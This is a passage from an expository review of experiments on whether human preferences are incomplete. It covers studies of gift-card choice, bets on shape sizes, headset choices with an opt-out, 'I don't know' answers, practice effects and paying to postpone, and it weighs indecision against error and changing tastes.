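If A and B are tied, she ticks both or neither whenever both are on the menu. If she can't rank them and follows undominated choice, she ticks both from the pair but drops only A once A+, a better version of A, joins them. This is Eliaz and Ok's test, but an analyst can still reinterpret a tie as an inability to rank, since undominated choice would then predict the same ticks. Under dominant choice the predictions differ, because she would tick both options in the pair if they were tied but postpone if she couldn't rank them.

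For each subject and each rule, Gerasimou searched for the ranking of the six options that came closest to the subject's 50 answers. If a ranking implied that two options tied for best, a subject who ticked only one of them made half a mistake, and a subject who ticked neither made a full one. A rule counted as a good explanation if the mistakes added up to five or less. This standard is demanding, since none of 10,000 simulated subjects who answered at random had a total below 13.

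According to Gerasimou's latest figures, one of the three rules explains about 55 percent of subjects well. Utility maximization best explains 33 percent, and incomplete preferences best explain 22 percent. Incomplete preferences were the best explanation far more often for people who could postpone choosing (44 of 135) than for those who had to choose (16 of 138). Of the 37 people who followed dominant choice, 30 had both ties and gaps in their rankings, so they seem to have treated the two differently.

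In the forced-choice group, when utility maximization was not the best-fitting rule, it was worse by an average of only 1.4 mistakes in 50 answers. Gerasimou gave exact draws to utility maximization, but six options allow 4,683 complete rankings and more than 200,000 incomplete ones, so a researcher should expect incomplete preferences to fit slightly better just because there are more rankings to try. In the free-choice group, the average difference was 5.7 mistakes, which is much more convincing, but utility maximization never predicts postponement, so every postponed choice counts as a full mistake against it. Much of the difference therefore supports incomplete preferences only if people postponed because they could not rank the options.

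People who postponed might have had reasons other than indecision. Suppose Ann knows that her tastes change, and she faces a menu of two. Choosing now will cost her £1.20 if she later pays to switch, while postponing costs 30 pence for certain. If she thinks the chance that she will pay to switch is above one in four, she should postpone, even though she has a complete ranking at every moment. On menus of three or four, she can instead tick everything except her least favourite option for free and decide at the end. Her ticks would then look like indifference. People did postpone most often on menus of two, 12 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent on menus of three and 4 percent on menus of four. Some of them may have been keeping their options open in this way, though Gerasimou looked for a systematic taste for flexibility and found no notable sign of one.

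Preferences may also have changed during the session. Gerasimou fitted the rules separately to the first and last 25 answers. Among the 74 free-choice subjects whom some rule explained well, only 15 had the same best rule in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from incomplete preferences to utility maximization, and 8 moved the other way. Perhaps some people worked out what they wanted as they went along, in which case their incompleteness was what Sen called tentative. The forced-choice group was steadier, with 50 of 77 keeping the same rule.

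Gerasimou could choose the menus in the experiment, and used 50 of the 63 possible ones. Researchers who can only observe menus, not choose them, have a harder task. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that without assuming completeness, the test becomes computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

### Bets on which shape is larger

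Experiments with postponement take place in stages, which gives people time to learn or change their minds. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, avoid this by putting several questions about the same two options on one page. They also choose options that rule out a conflict of tastes. A subject sees two shapes of nearly equal size and is offered a bet on the left one and a bet on the right one. Each bet pays 30 Canadian dollars if its shape is larger, so her only difficulty is judging the shapes.

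Each round contains three questions. Two of them ask how good each bet is compared with a lottery for the same prize that has a known chance of winning. The subject sets a lower and an upper bound on a slider, and she can make them equal if she wants to give a single number. If the computer selects one of these questions for payment, it draws a lottery with a random chance of winning, r, and applies this rule:

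- If r is above her upper bound, she gets the lottery.
- If r is below her lower bound, she gets the bet.
- If r is between the bounds, she gets the bet or the lottery with equal chances.

In the remaining question, she chooses between the two bets by filling an urn with 100 balls, each marked for the left or the right bet. A ball drawn from the urn determines which bet she gets. If she fills the urn with only one kind, she is choosing that bet outright.

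Suppose she thinks the chance that the left shape is larger is somewhere between 45 and 55 percent. Her answers depend on what she does with that range:

| How she decides | Answer for the left bet | Answer for the right bet | Choice between the bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settles on 50 percent and maximizes expected utility | 50 | 50 | any mixture |
| Values each bet by its lowest probability | 45 | 45 | mixes equally |
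| Ranks two options only if the whole range agrees, and otherwise randomizes | 45 to 55 | 45 to 55 | mixes |

The cautious person in the middle row mixes because exactly one of the two bets will win, so an equal mixture gives her a 50 percent chance whichever shape is larger. She still reports a single number for each bet. A coin toss between the left bet and a lottery is worth the average of the two to her, so it is never worth more than the better one. The person in the bottom row follows Bewley's model, but the experiment has no status quo for her to keep, so Halevy and colleagues assume that she randomizes instead.

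### Why the intervals contradict complete preferences

An interval for one bet does not establish incompleteness, because sufficiently general complete preferences can explain it as a liking for mixtures. Cettolin and Riedl found such intervals in an earlier experiment. Halevy and colleagues come closer to establishing incompleteness by asking about both bets. Suppose a subject answers 45 to 55 for each, and the computer draws a lottery with a 55 percent chance of winning.

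1. On the left question, she accepts a coin toss between the left bet and the lottery, although she could have set her bounds so as to get the lottery for sure. If her preferences are complete, she must find the toss at least as good as the lottery.
2. By the same reasoning, she finds a toss between the right bet and the lottery at least as good as the lottery.
3. If her preferences are also convex, then an equal mixture of these two tosses must be at least as good as the lottery as well.
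4. That mixture gives her the left bet a quarter of the time, the right bet a quarter of the time and the lottery half the time. Since exactly one bet wins, the bets contribute 25 percentage points to her chance of winning. The lottery contributes half of 55, which is 27.5. Her total chance is 52.5 percent.
5. She therefore finds a 52.5 percent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 percent chance, which nobody who wants the prize should do.

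Step 1 requires complete preferences. If a person can't rank the toss against the lottery, she may accept the toss without finding it as good as the lottery. Step 1 then fails, and so does the rest of the argument, which depends on it.

For any two upper bounds u<sub>L</sub> and u<sub>R</sub>, the same reasoning (with a weak form of transitivity when they differ) gives the condition

½ [ (u<sub>L</sub> + u<sub>R</sub>)/2 + ½ ] ≥ min(u<sub>L</sub>, u<sub>R</sub>)

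If the upper bounds are equal, they can't be above one half. The intervals alone break this condition, without any choice between the bets. The subject's decision to mix the bets equally creates a further contradiction for a narrower class of complete preferences, which includes the usual models of people who hold a set of probabilities. For that class, the two upper bounds can't add up to more than 1, and a bet to which she gives a half chance or less can't have an upper bound above one half.

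Halevy and colleagues also compare the intervals with the choice between the bets. Suppose a subject chooses the right bet outright but gives it an interval of 40 to 70 percent. If the computer draws a 40 percent lottery, she has accepted a coin toss between that lottery and the right bet. The toss wins 70 percent of the time if the right shape is larger and 20 percent of the time if the left one is. But she could have filled the urn with three balls for the right bet to every one for the left, which would have won 75 percent and 25 percent of the time. She chose the right bet alone over that better option, so with complete preferences she should have turned down the toss too. Complete preferences therefore require a subject who chooses a bet outright to give it a lower bound of at least 50 percent. They also require a lower bound of at most 50 percent for any bet she gives a chance of 75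 percent or less.

### What 218 people did

The subjects were 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto, who each completed 12 rounds online. In 53 percent of rounds, the answers fitted expected utility with a single probability, usually because the subject was certain which shape was larger or gave exactly 50 for both bets. In 41 percent of rounds, the subject gave an interval for at least one bet. The answers in 43 percent of these interval rounds contradicted every complete and convex preference that satisfies the weak transitivity condition, and the answers in 90 percent of them contradicted the narrower class.

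People mixed the two bets in 63 percent of all rounds. Halevy and colleagues sort these rounds by the simplest account that fits all three answers:

| Account of the mixing | All subjects and rounds | Nine main rounds, subjects who passed every check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference, with 50 for both bets | 32% | 36% |
| Convex preferences | 38% | 38% |
| Neither | 30% | 26% |

The convex share is a high estimate of how many mixing rounds complete preferences can explain, because it relies on a class of preferences with very little structure. Only about 10 percent of the mixing rounds fit the narrower class.

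The right-hand column covers the 114 subjects who passed three checks for confusion. In one check, the experimenters hid the shapes, and in the other two the larger shape was fairly easy to spot. Nearly half of the subjects failed at least one check, but excluding them and the check rounds lowers the unexplained share only from 30 to 26 percent. The share of subjects who contradicted convex preferences in three or more rounds falls more, from 42 to 30 percent, though excluding the check rounds also left fewer rounds in which to do so. Confusion probably explains some of the contradictions, but far from all of them.

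Other evidence also counts against carelessness. Subjects took longer to finish with the sliders when they contradicted convex preferences, a median of about 40 seconds compared with 35 otherwise. The contradictions were large. In rounds with intervals, violations of the condition on upper bounds averaged 0.14, compared with 0.025 in the example of 45 to 55.

A comparison between two pairs of shapes helps separate indecision from error. One pair was two squares and the other was two rectangles, and the areas were almost the same in both pairs. A subject only needs to compare one side of each square to compare the squares, but she has to weigh height against width to compare the rectangles.

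| | Squares | Rectangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Gave 50 for both bets | 50% | 18% |
| Gave an interval for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Contradicted convex preferences | 19% | 28% |
| Median response time | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

The small difference in accuracy between the two tasks was not statistically significant, so a researcher who saw only which shape people bet on would conclude that the tasks were equally hard and that people made errors at the same rate. But in their other answers, people tended to call the bets equal when comparing squares and to give a range when comparing rectangles. We would expect this if weighing two attributes against each other produces indecision even when the options are no closer in value. I would not put much weight on the exact share of ties, though, since 50 is also a convenient answer for someone who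 does not want to think further.

The amended Bewley model fits these intervals well on average. It predicts that a subject who gives a range from a to b for one bet will give a range from 1 − b to 1 − a for the other, so the four bounds should average exactly 0.5, however wide the ranges are. In 51 percent of rounds with intervals, the average was between 0.49 and 0.51. The narrower class of complete preferences requires the two upper bounds to add up to at most 1, but their sum averaged 1.26.

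An average of 0.5 is easy to produce, though. Someone who drags both sliders to cover the whole range from 0 to 1 will produce it, and so will someone who answers 0.4 to 0.6 for one bet and 0.5 for the other, a combination the model does not allow. Halevy and colleagues advise caution, because they did not design the experiment to test a particular theory of incomplete preferences.

The amended Bewley model also can't explain some of the contradictions that count against completeness. Of the 43 percent of interval rounds that contradicted convex preferences, the intervals alone account for about 18 percentage points. The other 25 come from a clash between the intervals and the choice between the bets, such as choosing the right bet outright after giving it a range of 40 to 70. The model rules out such a clash, because a person whose range for a bet includes 50 percent can't rank the two bets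 and so mixes them, while a person whose range is entirely above 50 percent chooses that bet. Incomplete preferences more generally can explain the subject who answered 40 to 70, if she let a coin decide on one question and just picked something on another. They less easily explain a subject who gives a bet a range of 60 to 80 and then mixes it equally with the other one, and who may simply have made a mistake.

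### How far the inference holds

No experiment can test completeness alone, so a contradiction might arise because one of the other assumptions is false. The example of 45 to 55 also assumes that people prefer a higher chance of the prize and that their preferences are convex. The first assumption is hard to doubt, so the case against completeness depends mainly on convexity. To keep completeness and give up convexity, one would have to say that the subject likes a toss between either bet and the lottery, but dislikes a mixture of the two tosses. People who enjoy uncertainty or randomizing for its own sake might have such preferences, but Halevy and colleagues report that neither explains their results.

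The comparison with the choice between bets also requires a limited form of transitivity. If a subject finds option A at least as good as option B, and option C beats A whichever shape is larger, she must prefer C to B. This is much weaker than full transitivity, which Halevy and colleagues never assume. The remaining assumption is that people treat each question, and each possible lottery within a question, separately.

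That last assumption is one reason Halevy and colleagues call their 30 percent a lower bound. Suppose a subject considers a whole slider question at once. If she gives a range of 45 to 55 and r falls within it, she gets the bet half the time and otherwise a lottery with an average chance of 50 percent. If she answers 50 instead, she still gets the bet half the time, but otherwise gets one of the better lotteries, whose average chance is 52.5 percent. Someone who noticed this would always give a single number, even if she had no idea how to rank the bet against the lotteries, and the experiment would miss her indecision.

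The other reason is that a person can give answers consistent with complete preferences without having them. A subject who can't rank the bets may answer 50 for both because it seems the natural thing to say, and she would then be classified as indifferent in the table above. Another may happen to choose a mixture that some convex preference allows. Any such subjects are counted among the other 70 percent.

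Mistakes, by contrast, inflate the 30 percent figure. About 4 of the 30 percentage points come from rounds in which the subject gave two single numbers and still fitted neither account, and these look more like mistakes than indecision. So 30 percent is a lower bound only if few of the contradictions are errors. The result for people who passed the checks suggests that this is roughly right, but I think 26 percent is the safer figure.

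The design is better at ruling out changing tastes, or in this case changing beliefs. If Ann draws a new belief before each answer, she still has only one belief when she answers, so she should give a single number for each bet and choose one bet outright, unless she thinks the chances are exactly equal. Her numbers might not add up to 100, but she would have no reason to give ranges. Karni's account of choice by passing impulse also has difficulty explaining why anyone would ask for a mixture, since a person who acts on an impulse picks one option. So do models in which people decide how much costly information to gather, because people in these models normally end up with a strict preference.

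Halevy and colleagues also reject two models that do predict randomizing. In a model by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, people dislike choosing with certainty, and how much they dislike it depends only on the probabilities with which they choose. A subject who answers exactly 50 in some round takes the bet outright over a lottery with a 49 percent chance of winning, so avoiding certainty must be worth less to her than about one percentage point in the chance of winning. Her dislike of certainty is the same in every round, so she should never give a wide range. Yet the same people gave single numbers in some rounds and ranges in others, and the ranges were 27 points wide on average.

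The other model is minimax regret, in which a person chooses to limit how much better she could have done. It does predict ranges, but they can be only a third as wide as her underlying range of beliefs. Since her beliefs can't span more than 100 points, no answer should span more than about 33. The model also limits where a range can lie, and 73 percent of the ranges people gave broke its conditions.

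After these exclusions, there is still good evidence that people sometimes can't rank two bets because they don't know the facts, but it isn't evidence about people whose values conflict. Subjects could end their indecision about the shapes by measuring them, but the person with the job offers may know everything about both jobs and still be unable to choose. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment is closer to her situation because subjects knew what each option was, but it relies on a more doubtful interpretation of why people tick several options or postpone choosing.

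The method of Halevy and colleagues is hard to apply to tastes. It relies on exactly one of two bets winning, which makes an equal mixture of the bets as good as a known 50 percent chance of the prize. An equal mixture of jobs A and B gives a 50 percent chance of each job, and there is no third option of known value that this mixture must match. Karni and Vierø propose separate measures for gaps in beliefs and gaps in tastes, and payment schemes that would give people a reason to reveal each truthfully.

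## Are people more consistent when they are allowed not to choose?

The person with the job offers gave cyclic answers only because she had to compare B with both A and A+. If she could have left those two questions blank, there would have been no cycle. This suggests an experiment, for tastes as well as beliefs, in which two groups get the same menus but only one group may decline to choose. The experimenter then checks which group contradicts itself less.

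Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this at the University of St Andrews in 2013–14 and again in 2018, using five headsets that had similar prices but were hard to compare. For example, some were basic models from famous brands, while the only wireless one was from a less familiar brand. Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. The forced-choice group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the free-choice group could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

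At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject, and she chose from it again. One subject in four won the headset she chose this second time. Winners paid £4 in the first experiment, or £6 in the second, if they had switched from one headset to another, and £1 or 50 pence if they had deferred the first time. A deferral cost money only if the subject won and the computer had drawn that menu, so each one cost less than a penny on average.

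About a third of the free-choice subjects (54 of 154) deferred at least once, and these subjects deferred on nearly half of the menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues then checked each subject's active choices (those in which she picked a headset) for contradictions, such as picking x when y was available and y when x was available. In the forced-choice group, 57 percent of subjects had no contradictions, compared with 71 percent in the free-choice group (p = 0.018). The gap was 14 percentage points in each experiment, though neither gap was statistically significant on its own.

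People might have deferred to get information. In the first experiment, subjects knew they could try out the headsets before their final choice, and that opportunity could be worth £1 even to someone with complete preferences. The second experiment removed the opportunity, and people deferred about as often. But it also halved the price of deferring, which may have kept the rate from falling.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 free-choice subjects from the first experiment because they deferred on menus with only one headset, where deferring could only lose them money. These were about four in ten of the free-choice subjects who had passed the comprehension quiz. Removing confused subjects from only one group could by itself create a gap in consistency between the groups. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the results are stronger when these subjects are included, along with a few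 who seemed to choose at random. This is only partly reassuring, because people who defer a lot make fewer choices that could conflict.

### Fewer choices, fewer chances to conflict

The same problem affects the main result. Eight free-choice subjects deferred on all of the menus or all but one or two, so they had almost no opportunity to contradict themselves. Dropping all eight would lower the 71 percent only slightly, to no less than 69, but everyone else who deferred also had fewer opportunities to contradict themselves.

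Subjects who decline to choose from some menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this with a measure devised by the economist Reinhard Selten. It is the share of subjects who are fully consistent minus the share of random choosers who would be fully consistent on the same menus. Someone who picks at random from all 26 menus has less than one chance in two billion of avoiding contradictions, so the forced-choice figure stays at 57 percent. For each free-choice subject, the researchers simulated random choices on only the menus where she had picked a headset. On average, about 10 percent of these simulated subjects were consistent, which lowers the free-choice figure from 71 to 61 percent.

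The correction shrinks the gap from 14 points to 4, which is less than one standard error for groups of this size. So the experiment gives good evidence that people contradict themselves less when they are allowed to defer, but only weak evidence that this has any cause besides their making fewer choices.

However, Selten's measure can also hide a real effect. If the person with the job offers must answer all three questions, she avoids a cycle 75 percent of the time, and so does someone who answers at random. If she may leave questions blank, she answers only one and always avoids a cycle, but so does someone who answers only that question at random. Her corrected score is zero in both cases, even though indecision caused all her cycles.

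In the free-choice group, about 68 of the 100 subjects who never deferred were fully consistent, compared with about 41 of the 54 (76 percent) who deferred at least once. If the forced-choice group contained the same mix of people, and those who would never defer behave the same in either group, then only about 37 percent of its would-be deferrers were consistent. Being able to defer thus seems to have roughly doubled their consistency. But random choices on the menus where the deferrers picked a headset would have been consistent about 28 percent of the time, so luck could account for much of the improvement.

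Selten's measure accounts for how many menus a person skips, but not for which ones. Suppose someone has a complete ranking and makes most of her mistakes when choosing between headsets she likes almost equally. If she can tell which choices are close and defers those, her remaining choices will contain fewer mistakes. A person whose tastes change might also pay 50 pence to wait until the end. An opt-out should therefore improve consistency if indecision causes the inconsistency, but also if error or changing tastes cause it, as long as people can tell which of their choices are likely to go wrong.

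### People who describe themselves as indecisive

If the opt-out works by sparing people choices they can't make, it should help indecisive people most. At the end of each session, subjects rated 22 statements such as "I find it easy to make decisions" and "It is hard for me to come to a decision". Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared the third of subjects with the highest indecisiveness scores with the third with the lowest:

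| Subjects with no contradictions | Forced choice | Free choice | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least indecisive third | 70% | 72% | 1.00 |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% | 0.003 |

Being allowed not to choose made almost no difference to how consistent decisive people were, but it made a 31-point difference for indecisive people. When they had to choose, indecisive people were significantly less consistent than decisive people (p = 0.033). Skipped menus can't explain that gap, because everyone in the forced-choice group chose from all 26 menus.

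Skipped menus may still explain part of the 31 points. Free-choice subjects who deferred had higher indecisiveness scores on average (0.44 compared with 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the indecisive group probably gained more from making fewer choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues do not report Selten's measure for the two groups separately. The timing of the questionnaire is another weakness, because having to make 26 awkward choices might lead people to describe themselves as indecisive. Among forced-choice subjects, 38 percent scored in the most indecisive third, compared with 32 percent of free-choice subjects, though this difference could easily be chance.

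The pattern of deferrals gives more direct evidence of gaps in people's rankings. One subject picked headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and picked z from a menu of z, w and y. She deferred when the menu was v and z, and when it was all four. The dominant-choice rule of the previous section predicts this for someone who prefers both v and z to the others but can't rank them against each other. The rule fitted better than utility maximization for 81 percent of the subjects who deferred, and it fitted perfectly for 30 percent of them. As in Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, the first figure overstates the support for incomplete preferences, because every deferral counts as a mistake under utility maximization. The perfect fits are stronger evidence, though they are easier to achieve for people who deferred on most menus.

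The opt-out helped less in a third experiment at the University of Alicante, where subjects chose between pairs of money lotteries drawn from a set of six. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 21 percent of the 100 forced-choice subjects and 27 percent of the 150 free-choice subjects had no cycles in their choices (p = 0.368). Within the free-choice group, 38 percent of those who deferred had no cycles, compared with 20 percent of those who never deferred. But subjects decided for themselves whether to defer, and those who did made fewer choices, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the opt-out than the one between the randomly assigned groups.

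Forced choice also can't easily explain the cycles of the 95 free-choice subjects who never deferred. Four in five of them had at least one cycle, although they could have skipped any pair. Either they didn't notice that they were undecided, they weren't willing to pay to avoid choosing, or something other than indecision caused their cycles.

### Letting people say that they don't know

Deferring is an indirect way to report indecision. Nielsen and Rigotti let people report it directly and had each person answer the same questions both with and without an opt-out. They recruited more than 1,300 people online, including 639 for the main experiment. Payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Each person made 25 comparisons with this gamble and 25 with a safer one that paid $9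 or $11. In one round they had to pick a gamble every time. In the other they could also say that they ranked the two exactly the same, or that they didn't know how they ranked them.

It is hard to give people a reason to answer honestly when "I don't know" is an option. If that answer led to a coin toss, people who like randomizing between options would choose it even if they had complete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told subjects that an algorithm would learn from their answers, ignoring any "I don't know", and then pick a gamble for them in a new choice. In one version, the algorithm estimated how much a person disliked risk and used this to predict her choice in a comparison she had not faced. In the other, it began with a random list of gambles. Each time she preferred a gamble to the reference gamble, it replaced one on the list with an improved version of the gamble she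 preferred.

Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that honesty is not always the best strategy under these rules. Someone who believed the random list already contained excellent gambles would not want to replace them by reporting her preferences. Someone whose attitude to risk did not fit the formula might do better by distorting her answers. A single "I don't know" also has little effect on what a person earns, so she might use it to avoid working out a ranking she could have reached.

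The results suggest that most people answered sincerely. People said "I don't know" in 2.6 percent of comparisons under one version and 2.7 percent under the other. When a gamble was compared with itself, 93 percent of people called the two the same, and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. But the payment rule may have had some influence. When Nielsen and Rigotti showed another 166 people the details of the risk estimate, 31 percent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 41 percent of people who had not automatically seen them (p = 0.071).

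In the main experiment, 39 percent of people said at least once that they didn't know, and those people gave that answer an average of 3.3 times out of 50. It made up only about 3 percent of all answers. Uncertainty about the word of the day was not the main cause. People who were sure of their estimate of the chance that it was a verb were almost as likely to say they didn't know as people who were unsure (36 percent compared with 43), and the overall share was still 37 percent when the experimenters stated the probability. This is evidence of gaps in people's attitudes to risk, which the experiment with shapes could not provide.

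People tended to call two gambles equal when their payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know which they preferred when the payoffs were further apart. We would expect this if they had trouble trading off a better payoff in one case against a worse payoff in the other. The gaps in their preferences also don't seem to come from failing to notice small differences, since people would then be unsure mostly about similar gambles.

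In a further treatment with 200 people, the share who said at least once that they didn't know rose to 76 percent. Some gambles in this treatment had hidden payoffs, and others gave the payoffs as formulas such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1), with x and y unknown. The result shows that people will say "I don't know" when they lack the information to answer. It is weaker evidence of gaps in their preferences, since a person can rank every amount of money and still not know what one of these gambles would pay.

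### How much does the opt-out explain?

When people had to pick a gamble, 4.0 percent of their choices violated transitivity. When they could decline to choose, the rate fell to 1.7 percent for strict preferences alone, but only to 3.3 percent when reported ties were included.

Nielsen and Rigotti say that ties and gaps can explain about a third of the violations under forced choice, because 29 percent of the violations involved a pair that the same person had called tied or unranked when allowed to. But such pairs were also involved in 22 percent of the cases where transitivity held. If people had violated transitivity no more often in cases with these pairs than in other cases, the overall violation rate would have been about 3.7 percent instead of 4.0. By this calculation, ties and gaps together explain about 9 percent of the violations, and it is unknown how much of that is due to gaps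 alone. The true share could be higher if people had gaps that they didn't report.

Nielsen and Rigotti use reversals to look for incomplete preferences that people did not report. When people had stated a strict preference between two gambles in the round with the opt-out, they chose the other gamble under forced choice 14 percent of the time. Ninety-five percent of people did this at least once. If each reversal counts as "indirectly revealed" incompleteness, 98 percent of people had incomplete preferences, including those who said "I don't know."

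This figure depends heavily on the number of questions. The average person stated a strict preference in about 45 comparisons. If she had a complete ranking but a 7 percent chance of reversing each answer by mistake, she would have a 96 percent chance of at least one reversal. Almost any plausible amount of error would therefore make nearly everyone appear to have incomplete preferences.

The experiment also provides direct evidence of error. In a few comparisons, one gamble paid more whether or not the word was a verb. No conflict of tastes or beliefs could leave such a pair unranked, yet people stated a strict preference for the better gamble only 89 percent of the time. If people made independent mistakes in 8 percent of their answers, they would contradict themselves about 15 percent of the time when they answered the same question twice. Error could therefore produce all the reversals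 in the experiment, though this doesn't establish that it did.

The best evidence that reversals reflect indecision is that they were more common on questions where other people more often said they didn't know. Across the gambles, the correlation between the two rates was 0.83 for one reference gamble and 0.80 for the other. But strength of preference could also explain this. If most people find two gambles nearly equal in value, more of them will make mistakes, and more may also say they don't know because the answer isn't obvious. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they can't distinguish indecision from this kind of stochastic choice. Their 39 percent is a reasonable estimate of how many people will report a gap in a simple task, while the 98 percent is better read as the share who either reported a gap or changed an answer.

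### Do preferences settle with practice?

People may also become more consistent by answering more questions. In the headset experiments, the odds that a forced-choice subject made an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 percent with each new menu, while free-choice subjects showed no clear trend. Leaving out everyone's first five choices reduces the gap between the groups from 14 to 8 points. Some forced-choice subjects may have started without a ranking and formed one because they had to keep choosing. If so, part of the benefit of letting people opt out is temporary.

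Dohmen and Gerasimou studied practice more directly, with 308 people in Britain and Germany. Subjects saw the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. They could always defer, at a cost of 50 pence or 50 cents if the computer drew that menu for payment. The table compares the first and last time that people saw the menus:

| | First time | Fifth time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never deferred, and all choices fit one strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
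| Active choices fit one strict ranking | 39% | 68.5% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Deferred at least once | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Skipped menus can't explain this improvement, because people deferred about as often at the end as at the beginning. We also wouldn't expect it from someone who tosses a new coin every time she faces two unranked options. Either people made fewer mistakes as they became familiar with the lotteries, or some of them formed rankings they did not have at first, in which case Sen would call their initial incompleteness tentative. All subjects could defer, so the experiment can't show whether an opt-out speeds up or slows down the improvement.

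Dohmen and Gerasimou also asked people which option they preferred in pairs where their first and fifth choices differed, without telling them which choice was which. People preferred their fifth choice 71 percent of the time and their first about 26 percent of the time. This suggests that many of the later choices reflected what people had come to want, although they may also have remembered and repeated a recent answer. People said they didn't know in only 3.5 percent of cases. This counts against the view that reversals generally reveal indecision, unless people were unaware of being undecided or had made up their minds by then.

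A person can also become consistent without discovering what she wants. She might start always choosing the lottery that is least likely to pay nothing. Her answers would fit a complete ranking, but she might not endorse the rule if someone pointed it out to her. She could apply such a rule quickly, so the shorter decision times fit this explanation as well as they fit learning. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou 2024, revised December 2025), a retitled version of the same study, describes people as converging on utility maximization, which leaves open how they got there.

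Ties can explain some changes of answer without either learning or indecision. About 26 percent of subjects made 75 decisions that all fit a single complete ranking, but for more than half of these subjects, the ranking has to include ties.

People deferred in about 2 percent of all decisions, and practice did not reduce this. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that the people who kept deferring may have had what Sen calls assertively incomplete preferences, because seeing the menu again did not help them rank the options. One pair accounted for 192 of the 486 deferrals in the experiment, and twenty people deferred on it all five times.

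But the lotteries in that pair looked complicated, with probabilities such as 0.625 and 0.225. They were made from a simpler pair in the experiment by halving the chance of every prize and giving the rest of the probability to winning nothing. Under the multi-utility model, a person who can't rank one of these pairs can't rank the other either, because halving every chance of winning doesn't change how each utility function orders the lotteries. Yet people deferred only 59 times on the simpler pair. Most of the deferrals on the complicated pair therefore seem to come from its awkward numbers or smaller expected winnings, not from incomplete preferences over the underlying lotteries.

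## Will people pay to postpone a hard choice?

A person who already knows which job she wants has no reason to pay for more time. If she finds job A at least as good as job B, keeping both offers open until next week is worth no more to her than having A, because she will end up with A or something equally good. If A's employer adds a small bonus for accepting today, she should accept, even if she finds the two jobs exactly equal. So a complete and stable ranking of the options can't fully explain why someone gives up money to choose later.

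If waiting is free, she loses nothing by it, and a delay tells an observer much less.

### Putting off a choice for free

In their repeated lotteries, Dohmen and Gerasimou combined the idea that indecision leads people to put off choosing, which they credit to psychologists, with the idea of charging people for the delay, which they credit to economists.

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir proposed that people are more likely to delay a choice, or to look for other options, when conflict between the options is high. Conflict plays no part in classical decision theory, in which a person gives each option a value and picks the highest. In several studies, Tversky and Shafir found that enlarging or improving the set of options could make people more likely to defer, keep searching or take the default. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and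 Tversky, 1993) tells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

Later work on deferral describes a similar pattern. Sudeep Bhatia, a researcher quoted by Medical Xpress (2016), says people defer more when the options involve large trade-offs or are equally appealing, and less when one option is much better. Consumer research has also found that the closeness of the options affects deferral less if people first practise putting a money value on the trade-offs. One possible explanation is that some of them were undecided only because they had not worked out how to weigh one attribute against another.

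The effect of conflict is less certain than these studies suggest. Researchers who tested it again with new data did not find a robust link between experimental manipulations of conflict and deferral. People do put off choices, but it is unclear how often conflict between the options is the reason.

Even if the effect is real, it does not require incomplete preferences. Ann, whose tastes switch at random between the two evaluations, could behave like Schelling. If job A is the only offer, it is worth 7.5 to her on average whether she accepts it now or later. Once B is also on offer, waiting is worth 9.5 on average, because she can then take A if she is following the first evaluation and B if she is following the second. Committing to either job now is still worth only 7.5, so the second offer gives her a reason to wait.

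When waiting is free, indifference could also account for many delays, because people who see little difference between options might easily put off choosing. In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) had 214 people choose among four paid tasks and let most of them pick as many as they liked from each menu. Only 15 percent always picked a single task when extra picks earned them nothing. Bouacida concludes that indifference was widespread, and allowing for incomplete preferences did not help him explain more of the choices.

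### Giving up a bonus to keep both options

Economists responded by testing whether people would give up money to wait. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked people to choose between a sure sum of money and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. In the first of two sessions, held a week apart, subjects could commit to either option or keep both and choose in the second session. Those who committed got a small fixed bonus, added to the sure sum or to both of the lottery's prizes.

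In the second session, the computer drew one of each subject's earlier decisions. A subject who had committed to an option received it and could not switch, while one who had postponed now had to choose, without the bonus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say a subject revealed incompleteness if she kept both plain options open rather than commit to the lottery with a bonus, and also did so rather than commit to the sum with a bonus. Everyone had to wait for the second session, so a wish to be paid sooner or later can't explain why some people postponed.

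The bonus makes this a version of the small-improvement test, so a subject who still preferred to keep both options was not indifferent. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". They also found that people were still risk-averse overall after allowing for this incompleteness. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, adds that measured indecision was about the same for riskier and safer lotteries. If people had postponed mainly because risk made them nervous, we would expect more postponement with riskier lotteries.

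An average significantly above zero is weak evidence of incomplete preferences, though. If the measure is the width of the range of sure sums over which a person postpones, it can't be negative, so a few careless answers would push the average above zero even if everyone had a complete ranking. One remedy is to include pairs in which one option is plainly better and count only the postponement above the level seen on those pairs.

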